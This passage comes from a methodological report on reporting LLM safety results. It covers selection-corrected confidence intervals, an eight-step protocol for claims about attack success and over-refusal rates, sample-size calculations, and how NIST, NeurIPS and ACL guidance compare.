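A conditional interval considers only the candidate that won and adjusts for the fact that it had to beat the runner-up. Sood shows that the corresponding test has a simple form. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the smallest and second-smallest p-values. The test confirms the winner if

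$$p_{(1)} \le \alpha\, p_{(2)}$$

At the 5% level, the winner's p-value must be no more than one-twentieth of the runner-up's, $p_{(2)}$. If every other candidate is poor, $p_{(2)}$ is close to 1 and the test makes almost no correction for the search. If the runner-up is nearly as good as the winner, the winner fails the test even when both scores are very high.

The interval becomes extremely wide for the same reason. The bound lies at the true value for which a score as good as the winner's would be 20 times less likely than one as good as the runner-up's. When the two scores are nearly equal, only a true value far worse than both makes their probabilities differ that much. The table gives the distance from the winner's score to a one-sided 95% bound for 16 independent, normally distributed scores, in standard errors:

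| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Conditional | Hybrid | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Near-ties are normal in a search. When 16 candidates are equally good, the top scorer leads the second by about half a standard error on average. At that lead, the conditional bound is more than twice as far from the measured score as the simultaneous bound. At a lead of 0.1 standard errors, the conditional bound for an attack success rate on 100 prompts would be about 105 percentage points from the measured score, so it would not rule out any possible rate.

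The hybrid interval reserves a small part of the 5% error allowance for a simultaneous interval and uses the rest for a conditional interval inside it. With 0.5% reserved, as in the table, the bound stays within 3.42 standard errors. Sood finds that the hybrid method always improves on taking the better of the two intervals, but only slightly.

A conditional interval offers a stronger guarantee than a simultaneous one. A simultaneous interval is correct 95% of the time on average over all possible winners, but may be wrong more often when one particular candidate wins (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*). The conditional guarantee suits a claim about a specific released checkpoint, whereas the average one may be enough for a claim about a selection rule.

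Bakshi and colleagues obtain shorter conditional intervals by adding controlled randomness to the choice, so that a close runner-up sometimes wins. The user sets how much selection quality to give up. In one of their simulations, standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. The team has to randomise when it makes the choice, so it can't apply the method to a finished search.

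These conditional and hybrid formulas assume that the team picked the highest value of one score. A team that weighed safety against helpfulness would need a new derivation for its own rule. Simultaneous intervals don't need one because they cover every candidate, so they remain valid however the team chose. With 16 candidates and two axes, a Bonferroni correction accounts for 32 bounds and places each 2.95 standard errors from the measured score. For the winner that scored 6% on 100 prompts, the upper bound on its true attack success rate is just over 16%, above the baseline's 14%.

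## A protocol for reporting two-metric results

A team that plans its evaluation before searching rarely needs to correct the selected model's score for selection bias, because it can freeze that model and test it on prompts that played no part in the choice. The protocol below lists the necessary steps in order and applies them to an invented example.

In the example, a team wants to make a chat model safer. The baseline is the original model, which has an ASR of 14% and an ORR of 19%. The team trains four safer copies with different settings and merges each with the original at four coefficients, which gives 16 merges. The team has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for selection and another 1,000 of each for the report set.

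### The eight steps

1. State the claim and any margin. The team writes that its released merge will have a lower ASR than the baseline and an ORR less than 1 point higher. It adds a second claim, that the same will hold on average over new training runs, and will test this only if the first claim passes. Writing the claims first stops the team from fitting them to the results.
2. Fix the metrics, benchmarks, judge and selection rule. The rule here is the best sum of standardised gains. This step prevents the team from picking the most flattering scatter plot, or from choosing a rival's setting less carefully than its own.
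3. Give every method the same tuning budget. The team also tries 16 settings of a rival method. Otherwise, the new method could get credit for a gain that came from a larger search. Zhang and colleagues go further and compare systems at several budgets fixed in advance, since a method that wins with 16 attempts may lose with four.
4. Select on one set. The winning merge has an ASR of 9% and an ORR of 14%, so it looks 5 points better on both axes. Luck alone could produce nearly the same leads (4.3 and 4.9 points for 16 equal, independent merges). Using a separate selection set keeps this inflation out of the published result.
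5. Freeze the choice. The team records the weights, system prompt, temperature and judge version for every model it will test. This prevents small repairs after a first look at the report scores.
6. Score the candidate and the baselines once on the report set. All the models answer the same prompts, which allows paired tests. The merge now has an ASR of 11.0% and an ORR of 18.2%. Scoring once prevents the team from going back to the search until a candidate passes.
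7. Repeat the training with several seeds. The team retrains the chosen copy five times, merges each result at the frozen coefficient and scores all five merges. It doesn't choose among them. This step guards against mistaking a lucky training run for a good method.
8. Publish every candidate's scores. The team releases the selection scores of all 32 settings and the answer-by-answer results on the report set. Readers can then see how large the search was and run their own tests.

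If the margin in step 1 is too loose, a method can pass without beating the tradeoff. In *The Safety Operator*, adding the short safety instruction to Gemma 3 1B lowered ASR from 26.5% to 13.8% and raised ORR from 11.6% to 19.6%, an increase of about 0.6 points in ORR for each point ASR fell. At that rate, lowering ASR by 3 points would raise ORR by about 1.9 points, so with a 2-point margin, a slightly stricter instruction could count as "safer at no cost". The team in the example therefore sets its margin at 1 point.

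### What the team may write

| Model | Settings tried | Selection ASR, ORR (%) | Report ASR, ORR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 14, 19 | 14.0, 19.0 |
| Rival method | 16 | 10, 17 | 11.9, 19.4 |
| New method, released merge | 16 | 9, 14 | 11.0, 18.2 |
| New method, mean of five new seeds | – | – | 11.8, 19.1 |

On the report set, 52 harmful prompts got compliance only from the baseline and 22 only from the merge. The 3.0-point fall in ASR has a standard error of 0.85 points, and the one-sided p-value is below 0.001. Among the harmless prompts, the baseline alone refused 29 and the merge alone refused 21. ORR therefore fell by 0.8 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on any rise is 0.4 points, which is inside the margin. The first claim passes, and the team may write:

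> We chose one merge from 16 candidates and tested it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts that we had not used for selection. It lowered ASR from 14.0% to 11.0% (95% interval for the fall: 1.3 to 4.7 points). ORR was 18.2%, compared with 19.0% for the baseline, and a rise of 1 point or more is unlikely (one-sided 95% upper bound on the change: 0.4 points).

The paper may not claim that the merge improves both metrics, because the p-value for the fall in ORR is 0.16. It also may not claim that the merge beats the rival method. The merge leads by 0.9 points on ASR and 1.2 on ORR, but if the two models gave different results on 61 harmful prompts, with the merge doing better on 35 and worse on 26, the p-value for safety alone would be about 0.15.

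The second claim, about the method, fails. Over the five new seeds, ASR fell by an average of 2.2 points. The interval for that average has to include variation from both prompts and seeds, which have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.3 points respectively, so it runs from 0.7 to 3.7 points. ORR rose by an average of 0.1 points, but the upper bound of its interval is 1.2 points, just outside the margin. The team can report these averages, but it can't say that the method makes models safer without raising ORR beyond the margin.

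### How many prompts the report set needs

Before scoring anything on the report set, the team should check that the set is large enough to detect the gain it hopes for. When two models answer different prompts, the number needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates. For a one-sided test at 5%, $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.842. Detecting a fall in ASR from 14% to 11% therefore takes

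$$n = \frac{2.487^2 \times (0.1204 + 0.0979)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

prompts per model. With 100 prompts, the team would detect this fall only 16% of the time. Halving the fall to 1.5 points raises the requirement to about 6,300.

A paired test usually needs fewer prompts. The team replaces the square bracket with $d - (p_1-p_2)^2$, where $d$ is the share of prompts on which the models disagree. In the example, the merge and the baseline disagreed on 7 of the 100 harmful selection prompts. If that rate holds, about 475 harmful prompts are enough, but an estimate of $d$ from 100 prompts is rough, so the team should allow a wide margin.

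Over-refusal is harder to test because its margin is only 1 point. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of harmless prompts. If the merge truly lowers ORR by 1 point, it has an 88% chance of passing the non-inferiority test with 1,000 prompts. If it leaves ORR unchanged, the chance is 41%, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,100 prompts. A team that expects no drop in ORR therefore needs many more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

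### A reduced version

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first. For a two-metric claim, one reasonable order is to start with the steps that need the fewest resources. Writing down the claim, counting the candidates and publishing their scores take almost none, so even the smallest project can do them. Separate report prompts come next, and repeated training comes last.

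If a benchmark has only 150 prompts per axis and the team can't write more, a report set of 75 would give an ASR of 14% a standard error of 4 points. Nested cross-validation makes better use of the prompts. The team should present the result, with an interval, as an estimate of how its selection rule performs, and claim dominance only if the gains are large. Even with all 150 prompts and 7% disagreement, ASR must fall by about 5 points or more for a paired test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

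A team that can do only one training run should avoid selection altogether. It can take the hyperparameters from earlier work, decide in advance to use the last checkpoint, and treat the baselines the same way. The score is then unbiased for that model even without a selection set. The team can measure how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints to get a rough idea of how much another seed might change the result. It should report that the result comes from one run and describe it as a property of the model, not of the method.

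### Questions for readers

Most published papers did not follow a protocol like this one, so readers have to work out what the missing information means. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent reports from the largest AI developers give little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others.

| Question | If the paper gives no answer |
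|---|---|
| Which data chose the reported model? | The published scores may have chosen it, so luck may have inflated the gains on both axes. |
| How many candidates did the team score? | The settings listed in the paper are a minimum, and readers can't estimate the inflation. |
| Did the baselines get as many attempts? | The lead may come from a larger search, and fresh prompts would not remove it. |
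| Did the team fix the benchmarks and judge before seeing scores? | A lead on one benchmark is weak evidence until others for the same axis agree. |
| What do the error bars cover? | They may cover only the randomness of the answers. A standard error based on the number of prompts is a better guide. |
| How many times did the team train the model? | The result describes one model and may not hold for the method. |
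| How large a loss would have counted? | "No significant loss" may only mean that the benchmark was small. |

A missing answer is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a result is false. It matters less when the gain is large. Luck in choosing among 16 candidates can't explain a 30-point fall in ASR on several hundred prompts, however the checkpoint was chosen. But a 3-point fall on the same prompts is hard to believe without answers to nearly all of these questions.

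### Cost, exploration and new attacks

The protocol may require more compute than some teams have. In the example, selection takes 6,600 answers (33 models and 200 prompts) and reporting takes 16,000 (eight models and 2,000 prompts). By comparison, Larsen's study of unstable refusals used about 70,000. Training takes more compute than generating answers, and the new seeds add five training runs to the four needed for the 16 merges. A team without enough compute can drop the claim about the method and keep the one about the released merge.

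NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts high computing costs as a reason to leave out error bars. This is reasonable for variation between training runs, but not for error from the choice of prompts, which a team can calculate from answers it has already scored.

The protocol leaves researchers mostly free to explore. They can invent new merges halfway through the search or drop a bad idea, because the report set stays unbiased however they found the candidate. The guarantees in Farzaneh and Simeone's tutorial likewise hold for a given list of candidates, whatever search produced it. Carro and colleagues describe their evaluation plans as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", and evaluators may return to an earlier stage and revise the plan as long as they document and justify each change. However, to claim dominance, a team that revises its method after seeing the report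 scores always needs new report prompts.

Exploratory results are also worth publishing if they are labelled as exploratory. After step 4, the team in the example could report that one of 16 merges looked promising on 100 prompts per axis and that they had not yet confirmed the gains. If the gains later disappear, the team could submit that result to the "Negative Results" category at NeurIPS (2026).

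Fresh prompts of the same kind don't test new attacks or uses. In *The Safety Operator*, the gains that held up on the test split mostly did not carry over to XSTest, and the researchers acknowledge that no version of their method transferred uniformly to outside benchmarks. A partial remedy is to name a second report set in step 2, with attack templates and harmless requests from a different source, and to publish its results separately.

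A second fixed set still can't measure how well the finished model resists an attacker who studies it and adapts. That requires people or programs that search for new attacks, and they should spend the same effort on the baseline as on the candidate and have the same access to both. Without such a test, the team should name the kinds of attack it used and limit its safety claim to those.

### Official guidance and conference checklists

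Current guidance covers several of the eight steps, but none of the three documents below covers a claim about two metrics. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major language-processing conferences, last updated its *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* for the October 2024 review cycle. The NeurIPS column describes the conference's 2026 paper checklist.

| Practice | International Network | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
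|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan before scoring | Best practice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Keep selection and report data separate | Yes | Disclose splits and how the team chose settings | Yes, except in special circumstances |
| Record the whole search | Yes, including discarded settings | Disclose computing used for unreported runs | Yes, including runs that did not do best |
| Tune baselines equally | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
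| Give error bars | Yes | Yes, naming the sources of variation | Yes |
| Set a margin for "no loss" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The International Network is the firmest about using separate data, and calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. But its guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing and adversarial attacks, so it applies to the capability axis but not to most of the safety axis.

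The guide's suggested split also suits a different purpose. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation. If the team in the example divided its 1,100 harmful prompts this way, it would have 220 to 330 for reporting, and its chance of detecting a 3-point fall in ASR would be only 51% to 66%, even with paired tests. The guide notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage. A team comparing two similar models should first work out how many items it needs for reporting, then use the rest for selection.

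ACL Rolling Review asks authors to say whether a score is a maximum, a mean or a single run, and to give the same model's validation score beside its test score. In the example, this easy check would show the lead shrinking from 5 points to 3.0 on ASR and from 5 to 0.8 on ORR. NeurIPS's rule on computing resources is a weaker guide to the size of a search. It can reveal many unreported training runs, but a search over hundreds of merge coefficients would barely change the total compute.

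Both checklists depend on honest answers and impose few penalties. A paper submitted to NeurIPS without the checklist faces rejection before review, but neither venue generally rejects a paper for answering "no" to a question. A paper can therefore disclose that its method was tuned on the test set and still be published.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft suggests publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, which would let readers run paired tests. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models argue that running each task several times should be a basic requirement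 rather than an option. Repeated runs would expose unstable refusals, but they can't replace a larger report set.

A companion document from NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, because the two need different measures of uncertainty. A claim to beat the safety–capability tradeoff is nearly always about the wider population. The intervals in *The Safety Operator* hold the prompts fixed, so they apply only to the benchmark itself.

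NIST has also begun testing models on data that developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026. A hidden report set makes it much harder to tune on the test data, by accident or on purpose. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text. For safety claims about language models, most teams still have to build a report set themselves and avoid looking at it early.
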